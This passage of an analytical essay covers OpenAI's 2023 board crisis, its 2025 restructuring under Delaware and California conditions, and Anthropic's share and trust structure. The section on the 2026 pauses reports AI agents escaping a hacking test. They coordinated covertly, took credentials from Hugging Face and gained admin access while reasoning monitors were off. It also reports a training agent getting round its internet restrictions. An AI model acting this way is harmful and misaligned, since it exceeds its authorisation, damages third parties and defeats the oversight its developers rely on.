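That autumn he took his concerns to the three independent directors, who asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

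On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, McCauley, Toner and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer website Quora, voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman as chairman. Fortune (2023) reported that they had not consulted OpenAI's largest investors. The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave in its announcement was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three others had left.

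On Saturday 18 November, investors led by Microsoft pressed for Altman's return. Around this time, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would collapse without him and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembers it, Toner answered that a collapse could be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think this was one of them.

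That weekend the board also discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever, who did not know which side had suggested it, opposed the idea and found the other directors "a lot more supportive". He recalled that practical obstacles ended the talks very quickly. Many people have since found the proposal bizarre, but OpenAI had said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a race, even if its investors got nothing.

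On Sunday 19 November, Murati tried to bring Altman back. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. He later testified that he had also offered to take any employees who left OpenAI.

On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter saying that they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Sutskever signed too and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Employees had been expecting to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would fall through if the company collapsed.

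On Tuesday 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive and Brockman would return with him, but neither would sit on the board at first. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. D'Angelo would stay, joined by two new directors: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The board would also commission an independent review. When Altman formally returned eight days later, OpenAI added that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the board.

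### What the review and the witnesses added

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

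OpenAI never released the full report. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. That does not make the findings wrong, and Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the two men's independence. But outsiders have to trust the summary, even though the dispute was about whether the company's leaders had told the truth.

More evidence came out at the trial in 2026. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive with her. Shivon Zilis, a former director who now works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication before ChatGPT's release. Toner cited Altman's resistance to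 oversight and doubts about his honesty, and said no single event had caused the dismissal. Altman denied trying to deceive the board and said he regretted the misunderstandings.

Sutskever's testimony weakened his own memo. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and he had not checked several of her claims with the people involved. For example, the memo accused Altman of lying about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released in November 2023, needed to go before the company's deployment safety board. Under questioning, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through that review or whether Altman had wanted it to, and that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

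Musk's lawyers put a version of the same accusation to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom they had paid at least $300,000 as an expert witness. He said that if Altman had skipped the review and falsely told others that none was required, a non-profit board could not accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. He seems right about the board's duty. But he was assuming those facts, and Sutskever's testimony shows that at least one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman didn't know them.

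### Why the dismissal failed

In a 2024 podcast that Musk's lawyer played in court, Altman said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure. On this reading, the directors had legal control of the company but needed the staff to keep working, Microsoft to keep supplying computers and investors to keep funding it. The Novo Nordisk Foundation used similar legal power successfully, but a drug maker keeps its patents and factories when its managers leave, whereas most of what made OpenAI valuable could have moved to Microsoft in a week.

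The large number of signatures is weaker evidence of support for Altman than it seems. Murati had supplied most of the evidence against him, yet she wanted him to stay and signed the letter because, she said, OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever, who wrote the memo, testified that he also signed to save the company from destruction. He said he had not been worried about losing his shares. Other employees may have been, and threatening to leave together was a fairly low-risk way to protect their shares.

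If this reading is right, a non-profit board needs its own advisers and sources of information as well as votes. It also needs a successor to the chief executive whom the staff will follow, and contracts that stop a major supplier from hiring the company's staff during a dispute.

On a second reading, the fault lay in how these particular directors acted. Sutskever thought they had rushed because they were inexperienced in board matters. He had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way, and was badly wrong. The memo named several people whom the directors might want to question, but he knew of no board discussion about doing so. The need for secrecy reasonably excuses some of this, since each interview would have made Altman more likely to hear of the plan and organise against it. But the dismissal was public by Friday afternoon, and the directors still told staff and investors almost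 nothing beyond their first statement. They may have been protecting Murati, whose screenshots filled the memo and who was by then running the company.

This would be a more hopeful result for non-profit control, because better preparation could fix the problem. The directors could have hired an outside lawyer to check the memo's main claims, secured Murati's support before the vote, and published a few dated examples of what Altman had done. That might have divided the staff. I doubt it would have been enough on its own, since Murati knew the evidence better than anyone and still wanted Altman back.

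The third reading, that the directors were wrong to dismiss Altman, has some support from WilmerHale's finding that his conduct did not require removal and from the amount of hearsay in the memo. But a board may dismiss a chief executive even when his conduct does not require it. Four people who had worked closely with Altman, two as executives and two as independent directors, testified that he had misled people. A non-profit board with a safety mission and few sources of information has a stronger reason to insist on candour than an ordinary company's board, which might overlook such conduct while profits were growing. The decision was probably defensible, although the directors had not done enough work to be confident in it.

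If the directors were wrong, the staff and investors corrected a mistake that the law would have let stand. A board without a stake in the profits can still misread the evidence, and its independence makes its mistakes harder for anyone else to undo. But employees and a supplier could have reversed a good decision just as easily, and they would have put much the same pressure on OpenAI's board whether it was right or wrong.

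By Monday, even a director who cared only about the mission had a good reason to give in, because most of the staff might otherwise have continued the same work at Microsoft, an ordinary corporation with no non-profit above it. The directors could still bargain, because only they could appoint their successors. They kept D'Angelo on the board, kept Altman and Brockman off it, and got their outside review. Altman rejoined the board less than four months later, on the day OpenAI announced that the review was complete.

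## OpenAI since 2024: restructuring under conditions set by two states

In December 2024, thirteen months after Altman's return, OpenAI announced a plan to end the non-profit's control of the company. Its business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The non-profit would own some of those shares and spend the proceeds on charity.

Investors had given OpenAI a strong reason to restructure. *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, a Mint article by a scholar of non-profit accountability, reports that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless the company became a more traditional business with no cap on profits.

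OpenAI needed two state attorneys general not to oppose the plan, Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it operates. Jennings had opened a review in October 2024, and the open letter *Not for Private Gain* urged both of them to stop the plan. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed course and said the non-profit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. The claim is plausible because either official could have sued OpenAI, though Jennings had an obvious interest in taking the credit.

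On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalisation, an exchange of old claims on a company for new shares. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of OpenAI Group PBC, a stake then worth $130 billion. The deal removed the cap on investors' returns. Two months later, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment in OpenAI.

Whether the Foundation got a good price depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and staff collect $1 trillion before the non-profit received anything. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion in total, the non-profit would have received nothing under the old terms and would receive $130 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the non-profit would have received $4 trillion under the old terms and would now receive $1.3 trillion. It would receive the same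 amount under both if the total were about $1.35 trillion. The Foundation gave up most of its claim on the extreme success the cap was meant for in exchange for a much larger share of ordinary success.

The deal also reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, which had mattered a great deal in 2023. Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, according to Fortune (2025), though OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's computing services.

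### How 26% of the stock can choose the whole board

The Foundation's power comes from a special class of shares, Class N common stock. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation alone can appoint the company's directors while it holds this stock, and it can also remove them.

Suppose the alarm maker has 100 ordinary shares and one special share, which alone elects the directors. Its non-profit owns the special share and 26 of the ordinary shares. Investors own the other 74, so they collect 74% of the dividends but elect no directors. If the company sells investors another 100 ordinary shares, the non-profit's portion of the dividends falls from 26% to 13%, but it still appoints every director. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's ten-vote shares give it less secure control, because enough new shares could eventually outvote them.

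The Foundation could still lose this power, because its board may choose to give up the Class N stock. The board would have to defend that decision as serving the mission, which it has a legal duty to do. The memorandum also gives the Foundation the exclusive power to appoint the company's directors but doesn't describe the power to remove them as exclusive. Other shareholders might therefore be able to dismiss a director, although the Foundation would choose the replacement.

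The Foundation has a large financial stake in the company it controls, so it isn't strictly an outside guardian. If a safety delay cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a stake worth $130 billion would lose $13 billion. The non-distribution constraint prevents directors from profiting personally, but a conscientious director might still reason that $13 billion of medical research outweighs a small risk from releasing a model early.

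### What the two states required

The two officials agreed not to object, each on largely the same conditions. The most important, clause 8 of California's memorandum, requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues.

This is much stricter than ordinary PBC law, which requires directors to balance profit against the public benefit but rarely overrides their decisions about how to do so. If the alarm maker's charter had such a clause, its directors would violate it by skipping a test to protect sales, even if they had discussed the decision carefully.

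But nearly every decision to release a model is both a commercial and a safety decision, so somebody has to decide which rule applies. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security". The clause also bars directors from considering profit as an end, but not as a means to the mission. A director can still make the familiar argument that OpenAI needs revenue to stay ahead of less careful rivals, and that staying ahead serves humanity. A director who believes this can vote for the profitable course while considering only the mission.

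Clauses 9 to 11 cover the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI made an independent board committee in 2024 (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). The committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety, and can require precautions up to halting a release. It can do so even when a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds, so managers can't get around the committee by setting lenient ones.

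The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors get. This access is sensible, given that the old board was so poorly informed that it learned of ChatGPT from Twitter. But the committee's authority is less secure than it looks, because the Foundation's full board granted it and can apparently change it, as long as California is notified of any material change beforehand.

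Clause 14 required the Foundation to have at least one more director, besides Kolter, who does not sit on the company's board, within a year. The other conditions fill in the structure:

| Clause | Requirement | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The company publishes OpenAI's 2018 charter as the principles it will follow | OpenAI judges for itself when the charter's promises apply |
| 7 | The Foundation must approve a change of mission, a sale of the company or most new shares that elect directors | Most Foundation directors also sit on the company's board |
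| 13 | The company gives the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge | The Foundation has to ask |
| 15 | Most of the company's directors are independent | The company's board decides who counts as independent |
| 17 | The company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | The company chooses most of the contents |
| 19 | California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or mission | California gets notice but no veto |

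Clause 4 preserves the charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to success. OpenAI's newer principles omit this promise, but the charter was still on the company's website in September 2026. Delaware's version of the condition requires the company to use the charter's principles to carry out its mission.

Both states reserved the right to enforce these conditions in court, according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, an article on the deal. California and OpenAI agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco would settle disputes, and neither can end the memorandum without the other's consent. Bonta's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having told him the truth and left out nothing material. His office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review a major transaction and meet the company's senior managers every quarter.

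However, the memorandum sets no fines, and its notice requirement is too narrow for many purposes. OpenAI must give the states 21 days' notice of a sale of the company, but not of a decision to shorten a safety test.

The attorneys general also have interests of their own, as the one in the Hershey case did. California's memorandum opens with several paragraphs on jobs, investment and tax revenue, and its first clause keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state. OpenAI must give the same notice to move its headquarters out of California as to change its mission. Bonta's safety conditions may still be sincere, but OpenAI could probably offer economic commitments to California the next time it wants something from the state.

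Critics disagreed about how much the deal had achieved. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). He seems to have overlooked November 2023, when the non-profit at least tried to do so. The coalition behind the open letter was more positive. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) described the outcome as still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but a substantial improvement on the original plan.

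### Eleven directors, nine of them on both boards

By September 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board. If those nine let profit influence a safety decision at the company, the Foundation's board could dismiss them, but they hold most of its seats. When the restructuring took effect, three of the four members of the safety committee also sat on both boards, since Kolter was then the only Foundation director who did not.

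This overlap has an advantage. In 2023 the directors had legal power but too little information. People who sit on the company's board know much more about what it is doing, and are less likely to dismiss a chief executive based on unchecked screenshots. But in that crisis the directors acted only because they were independent, and a board of insiders might never have received Sutskever's memo.

On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation met the requirement for a second separate director by appointing Paul Christiano. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He later founded a non-profit that works on the same problem. The Foundation said he would join the safety committee and be a non-voting observer on the company's board, and described him as an independent voice on whether the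 industry's safeguards are adequate.

He is probably the most qualified person the Foundation could have found for the committee. He also advises a US government centre that evaluates frontier models, where he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and anything else to do with OpenAI. Despite this expertise, the nine other directors can outvote Kolter and Christiano on any decision of the full board if they agree with one another.

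*OpenAI Report Card*, a website that grades the company's first year under the agreement, calls the appointment a last-minute public relations move that met the minimum requirement but not its intent. The timing does look convenient, since OpenAI was then being criticized for a serious safety failure. But a company that wanted only good publicity could have chosen someone much less likely to cause it trouble.

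The same critics raise a more serious objection about conflicts of interest. They point to a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed about two months after the agreement with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally owned shares. They put Altman's total stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. Owning shares in a supplier gives a director a way to profit that the non-distribution constraint doesn't prevent, as owning the building did for the nursing home manager who raised the rent, though it doesn't prove that the contract was bad for OpenAI.

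*OpenAI Report Card* is less reliable on safety staff. Its summary claims that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but its longer account spreads these closures over roughly two years, so some came earlier. The report also states that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the safety committee properly, whereas clause 13 requires the company to supply whatever the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the Foundation's view prevails.

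That makes the apparent lack of staff harder to excuse. The coalition's later report, Not For Private Gain (2026), found no public evidence that anyone works full time for the Foundation on overseeing the company. The committee's members are all part-time directors. The company would have to provide analysts, engineers and access to models free of charge if the Foundation demanded them. If it has not, its directors most likely don't think they need them.

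### "Safely" and the $167 billion

In its tax filing for 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI dropped both "safely" and the words about financial return from its filing for 2024, which became public in November 2025, and critics treat the edit as an admission that its priorities have changed.

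The change has limited legal effect because the binding mission is the one in the non-profit's certificate of incorporation, which the memorandum fixed in place. Delaware's account of that mission still includes developing the technology safely, and clause 8 gives safety a stronger position in the company's charter than a word on a tax form could. The deletion does show how OpenAI's managers preferred to describe themselves when they had a choice. Dropping the second phrase was accurate, since a company that had just promised investors uncapped profits could no longer claim to be unconstrained by financial returns.

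A tax filing obtained by the New York Times in December 2026 valued the Foundation's interests in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The total included $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The non-profit had started 2025 with about $14 million.

The Foundation's giving has grown more slowly. It granted $7.6 million in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025, roughly 0.02% of its year-end assets. In March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion over the next year for health research, the effects of AI on jobs and other causes (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). It seems to be meeting this pledge. 金融界 (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reported in December that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants in eight months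 and paid out several hundred million.

The OpenAI Foundation doesn't have to follow the rule that ordinary private foundations spend about 5% of their assets a year, which in its case would be more than $8 billion. Its wealth consists of unlisted shares in one company, so it couldn't easily spend at that rate, and giving money away before anyone has worked out what to do with it makes little sense. Still, OpenAI's leaders expect transformative AI very soon, and if they are right, grants made in ten years will come too late to prepare anyone for it.

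The OpenAI Foundation's hiring has matched its spending. By March 2026 it had recruited heads of life sciences, AI resilience and civil society work, a finance chief and a director of operations, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, testified that spring that the company "ensures safety", while the non-profit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff and may not have meant to describe the Foundation's legal role, but his answer fits its hiring. The example of the Danish foundation with a long history in tobacco suggests that a foundation can spend billions on curing diseases and still fail to supervise the company that funds it.

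### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. They took internal credentials from Hugging Face and copied some of its private code. They also gained administrator access to OpenAI's research systems.

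OpenAI had missed several warnings. Agents that were supposed to work separately had been exchanging messages on an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. The monitors it normally uses to read its models' reasoning were not running. The company did not realise that its own agents were responsible until about a week after the attack, when Hugging Face had already made it public.

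Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with clause 8 because of these events. They are a fair reason to investigate but weak evidence that anyone put profit first, because staff who cared only about the mission could also have misread the danger. What staff said about cost and delay when they decided to carry on would settle the question.

The attack also exposed a gap in the conditions. The states explicitly gave the committee the power to halt a release, but the damage came from testing models that hadn't been released. The committee also oversees development, so its broader power to require precautions may well cover training and testing, but the memorandum doesn't specify this.

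OpenAI then slowed down several times:

- On 7 August it announced that it would slow work on Astra, its next frontier model, until it had better safeguards, because the model might be dangerously good at hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).
- On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in some of its training. It restarted its largest training run ten days later.
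- In late September, after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions, it paused most other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported.
- On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

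The first two decisions followed from OpenAI's promise in its *Preparedness Framework* to add safeguards during development, and not only before release, if a model reaches the level of danger OpenAI calls Critical. Its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) listed the Hugging Face attack and the possibility that Astra would reach that level among the reasons for the new precautions.

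OpenAI had promised to add safeguards for Critical models to the framework before it had such a model, but it still had not done so when it classed Astra as Critical in September. Not For Private Gain complains that the company was improvising. The coalition also notes that OpenAI published a narrower framework in May 2026 to comply with state and European rules. California can penalise breaches of the narrower framework but not of the older one that OpenAI advertises, and the narrower one leaves out the commitment to stop developing a Critical model.

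It is unclear whether the Foundation or its committee ordered any of these decisions, approved them or only learned of them. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Otherwise, public accounts attribute the decisions only to "OpenAI", which could mean Altman, Kolter or someone else.

OpenAI's written procedures suggest that managers, rather than the committee, make the initial safety decisions. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the committee oversees those decisions. The August rules gave a similar role to staff. Fortune (2026) reported that when the monitoring system raises an alarm, safety, security and research teams must pause the training run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Leaving this decision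 to staff is sensible, because a committee of part-time directors could not meet in half an hour. But managers wrote the rule and can change it, unless the committee makes it a condition.

The best evidence that the committee has an effect comes from before the summer. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had "formally requested a delay" of a model twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said nobody had pushed back. This is more than Weissman thought the non-profit had ever done, but how much more depends on details that OpenAI has not published. A two-day delay to a minor model would cost OpenAI almost nothing, while a month's delay to a flagship would show that it kept its promise at great expense. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asks only for what they would have done anyway.

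Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI money. EconoTimes (2026) reported that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and that the quarter was running nearly 20% below internal projections. Many things besides a missing model could explain that. The cost may also have been fairly short-lived, since by early December OpenAI was preparing to release a newer model, GPT-6.2 Cyber.

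A purely self-interested company might have made the same decisions. The agents had read hundreds of OpenAI's own stored credentials, California's attorney general had opened an investigation, and customers have little use for a model that exceeds its instructions. Self-interest easily explains the two-week pause. It explains the shelving somewhat less easily, because OpenAI gave up a planned flagship release while its rivals kept selling theirs. The shelving is evidence that a company under heavy commercial pressure can hold back a product. It is not yet evidence for non-profit control, but it would be if minutes showed that the committee had insisted on shelving the model when managers wanted to release it.

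OpenAI could publish those minutes, or a summary of them, without revealing anything dangerous. Its first annual report on the mission was due around the end of October 2026, and Not For Private Gain had asked that the report cover when and how the committee used its powers. In November, OpenAI began letting four outside research groups assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, as it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. If these groups report directly to the committee, they could give it the independent information that the board lacked in 2023.

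### Musk v. Altman

Kolter and Taylor gave their testimony in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI. Musk's central claim rested on charitable trust law, which requires people who accept money for a charitable purpose to use it for that purpose. He argued that the defendants had broken this rule by using his donations to build a business that made them and their investors rich.

Musk's case went to trial in a federal court in California in the spring of 2026. Because judges traditionally decide claims about trusts, the jury was advisory, and its findings did not bind the judge. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the court dismissed his claims.

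The law gives plaintiffs a limited number of years to sue once they know, or should know, about the alleged wrong. Musk took part in the talks about a for-profit company in 2017, and OpenAI publicly announced its partnership in 2019, but the federal case dates from 2024. OpenAI won on timing, so the court never decided whether it had betrayed its charitable purpose, and the verdict doesn't vindicate the restructuring. A successful appeal on timing would only reopen the case for a court to decide the merits.

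Time limits on lawsuits are poorly suited to mission drift, though they are reasonable in general because memories fade and people need to rely on settled arrangements. A charity that changes gradually may never take a single step that obviously justifies a lawsuit, and by the time a donor is sure of the direction, the early steps are too old to challenge. A donor who sues at the first sign of drift will have little evidence.

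Musk was also poorly suited to represent the public interest. He had once wanted to control OpenAI himself and now owned a competitor, so he would have gained from its defeat whatever happened to its mission. But few disinterested people have both the money and the legal standing to bring such a case. The trial did produce sworn evidence that no regulator had made public, including almost everything outsiders know about the safety committee's work.

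With Musk's case dismissed, the main enforcers of OpenAI's purpose are its own Foundation and the two attorneys general. Under Delaware law, Jennings represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, but only Delaware's voters elect her. A person in Kenya or India who thinks OpenAI is taking unacceptable risks can write to her but has no obvious way to make her act.

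This still protects OpenAI's purpose better than anything protected Google's pledge on weapons or xAI's benefit-corporation status. Jennings and Bonta have already forced OpenAI to abandon a plan that its managers and investors wanted, while no official had a comparable charitable purpose to enforce at Google or xAI. OpenAI had announced that plan months in advance, and the investigation of the Hugging Face attack will test whether they can do the same for safety decisions that the company makes in private.

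### Selling shares to the public

OpenAI has been preparing to list its shares. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain cited reports of a listing in 2027 or sooner, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* described the plan as "now-delayed". A delay probably helps the Foundation by giving it time to settle how its powers will work in a listed company before new investors arrive with their own expectations.

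In principle, the Class N stock can remain unchanged after a listing, since the public would buy shares that don't appoint directors. The danger is in the negotiations before the listing, when banks and large investors may ask for a vote on directors or a narrower definition of the safety decisions in which their interests don't count. The Foundation would have to approve a vote on directors and could refuse, but the company might be able to narrow the definition without formal approval by changing how it interprets the words.

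A listing would also let more shareholders sue over the balancing duty. At OpenAI's value when it restructured, they would have needed about $10 billion of shares to do so, and a listing would cut that to $2 million. A campaign group could raise that much. So could a hedge fund that thinks OpenAI is too cautious, although clause 8 would give the directors a good defense against the fund's suit.

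## Anthropic's structure: an independent trust, seven founders and public shareholders

Anthropic went public before OpenAI, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion from a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The new shareholders own part of the company but have little control over it. A trust with no financial stake chooses most of the directors, and the seven founders have just over half the votes on most other matters.

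### Why Anthropic has no non-profit parent

All seven founders used to work at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was OpenAI's vice-president for research and wrote most of its 2018 charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that the founders say they left to build a company that put safety first from the beginning. OpenAI declined to comment on their account.

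Anthropic's founders made it a public benefit corporation (PBC) rather than setting up another non-profit with a company underneath it. In 2023 they added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which does not own or run the company. The trust's main power is to elect directors, at first one out of five and later a majority (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

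Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it chose this design because it wanted directors with the "accountability and incentives" to balance the interests of investors and the public when a decision would have consequences far beyond the company. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had advised OpenAI and spoke with Anthropic while it was planning the trust, gave a plainer explanation in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*: "They don't want their company to fall apart."

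The trust already existed when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, so that crisis can't have inspired it. The crisis did make Anthropic's investors and customers nervous, and the company's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent the weekend assuring them that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. A spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee.

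Hadfield thought it could happen at Anthropic too, and I think she was right. The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, but it can elect a majority of the board, and a company's board can normally dismiss its chief executive.

It also gives Anthropic's directors a weaker duty than OpenAI's directors now have. OpenAI's directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety questions, while Anthropic's directors, including those the trust chose, must weigh those interests.

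### Five classes of shares

Anthropic separates profits from votes more thoroughly than the alarm maker did. Its cover page to investors, in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | General votes | Claim on profits | Special power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | 49.9% in total | Yes | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% | No | None |
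| T | The trust | None | No | Elects and removes most directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | No | Votes on certain limited matters |
| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes | Generally becomes Class A when sold to outsiders |

The single Class F share gains votes as the number of Class A votes grows, so it always holds 50.1% of the total. If Class A holders have 1,000 votes, Class F has about 1,004. If Anthropic later issues enough shares to bring the Class A votes to 2,000, Class F will have about 2,008. Selling shares to new investors can therefore dilute the founders' claim on profits without weakening their control.

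Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority normally decides, according to the news site Libnanews's account of the final prospectus. Four founders can therefore outvote the other three and all public shareholders combined, although some decisions require more than four founders to agree.

If the founders can't form a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A votes in proportion. For example, if Class A holders vote 600 to 400 for a proposal, Class F adds about 602 votes for it and 402 against, so the Class A result stands. In Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer says he would not have thought of leaving the tie-break to the public.

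This arrangement gives no single founder the control that Elon Musk has at SpaceX or Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta. It partly answers the objection Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made to Musk in 2017, that his plan could leave one person in absolute control of AGI. But the seven founders may rarely disagree about anything important. They have stayed together since leaving OpenAI, two of them are siblings, and all hold similar stakes.

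The founders also own ordinary Class A shares. A Russian report, Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, puts their combined holding after the listing at about 22% of that class. If they all vote the same way, they have 50.1% of general votes from Class F plus 22% of the remaining 49.9%, or about 61% in total.

Founder control was a late addition. The lawyer writing for Legal 500 compared seven drafts of the filing and found no founder share in the first, which would have given public shareholders much more say over any director the trust did not choose. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) drew attention to investors' power that June, before news of the founder share came out. The founder share has since removed most of that power.

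In the filing, Anthropic justifies the change by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also warns investors that the structure could lead to decisions that hurt the share price. The founders know the technology and the mission better than most investors would. But the share, which has no expiry date, protects the mission only while at least four founders want to protect it.

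Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Twitter's directors would have had to accept Musk's very high offer even if they had thought him unfit to own the site. Anthropic's directors could refuse such an offer because the company is a PBC. The founders' votes would probably defeat a hostile bid anyway, but they would not protect the directors from a lawsuit for refusing it.

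### The seven seats

In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, LessWrong forum writer loops (2026) worked out who held each board seat in early October, six weeks before the listing. The last column shows who chooses each director now.

| Seat | Director in early October 2026 | Who chose the director | Who chooses after the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dario Amodei | Common shareholders | General vote, which the founders control |
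| 2 | Daniela Amodei, the company's president | Common shareholders | General vote, which the founders control |
| 3 | Yasmin Razavi | Preferred shareholders | General vote, which the founders control |
| 4 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | The trust | The trust |
| 5 | Chris Liddell, a former White House official | The trust | The trust |
| 6 | Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug maker Novartis | The trust | The trust |
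| 7 | Vacant | The trust | The trust |

The founders gained most from the change to the third seat, which used to belong to preferred shareholders.

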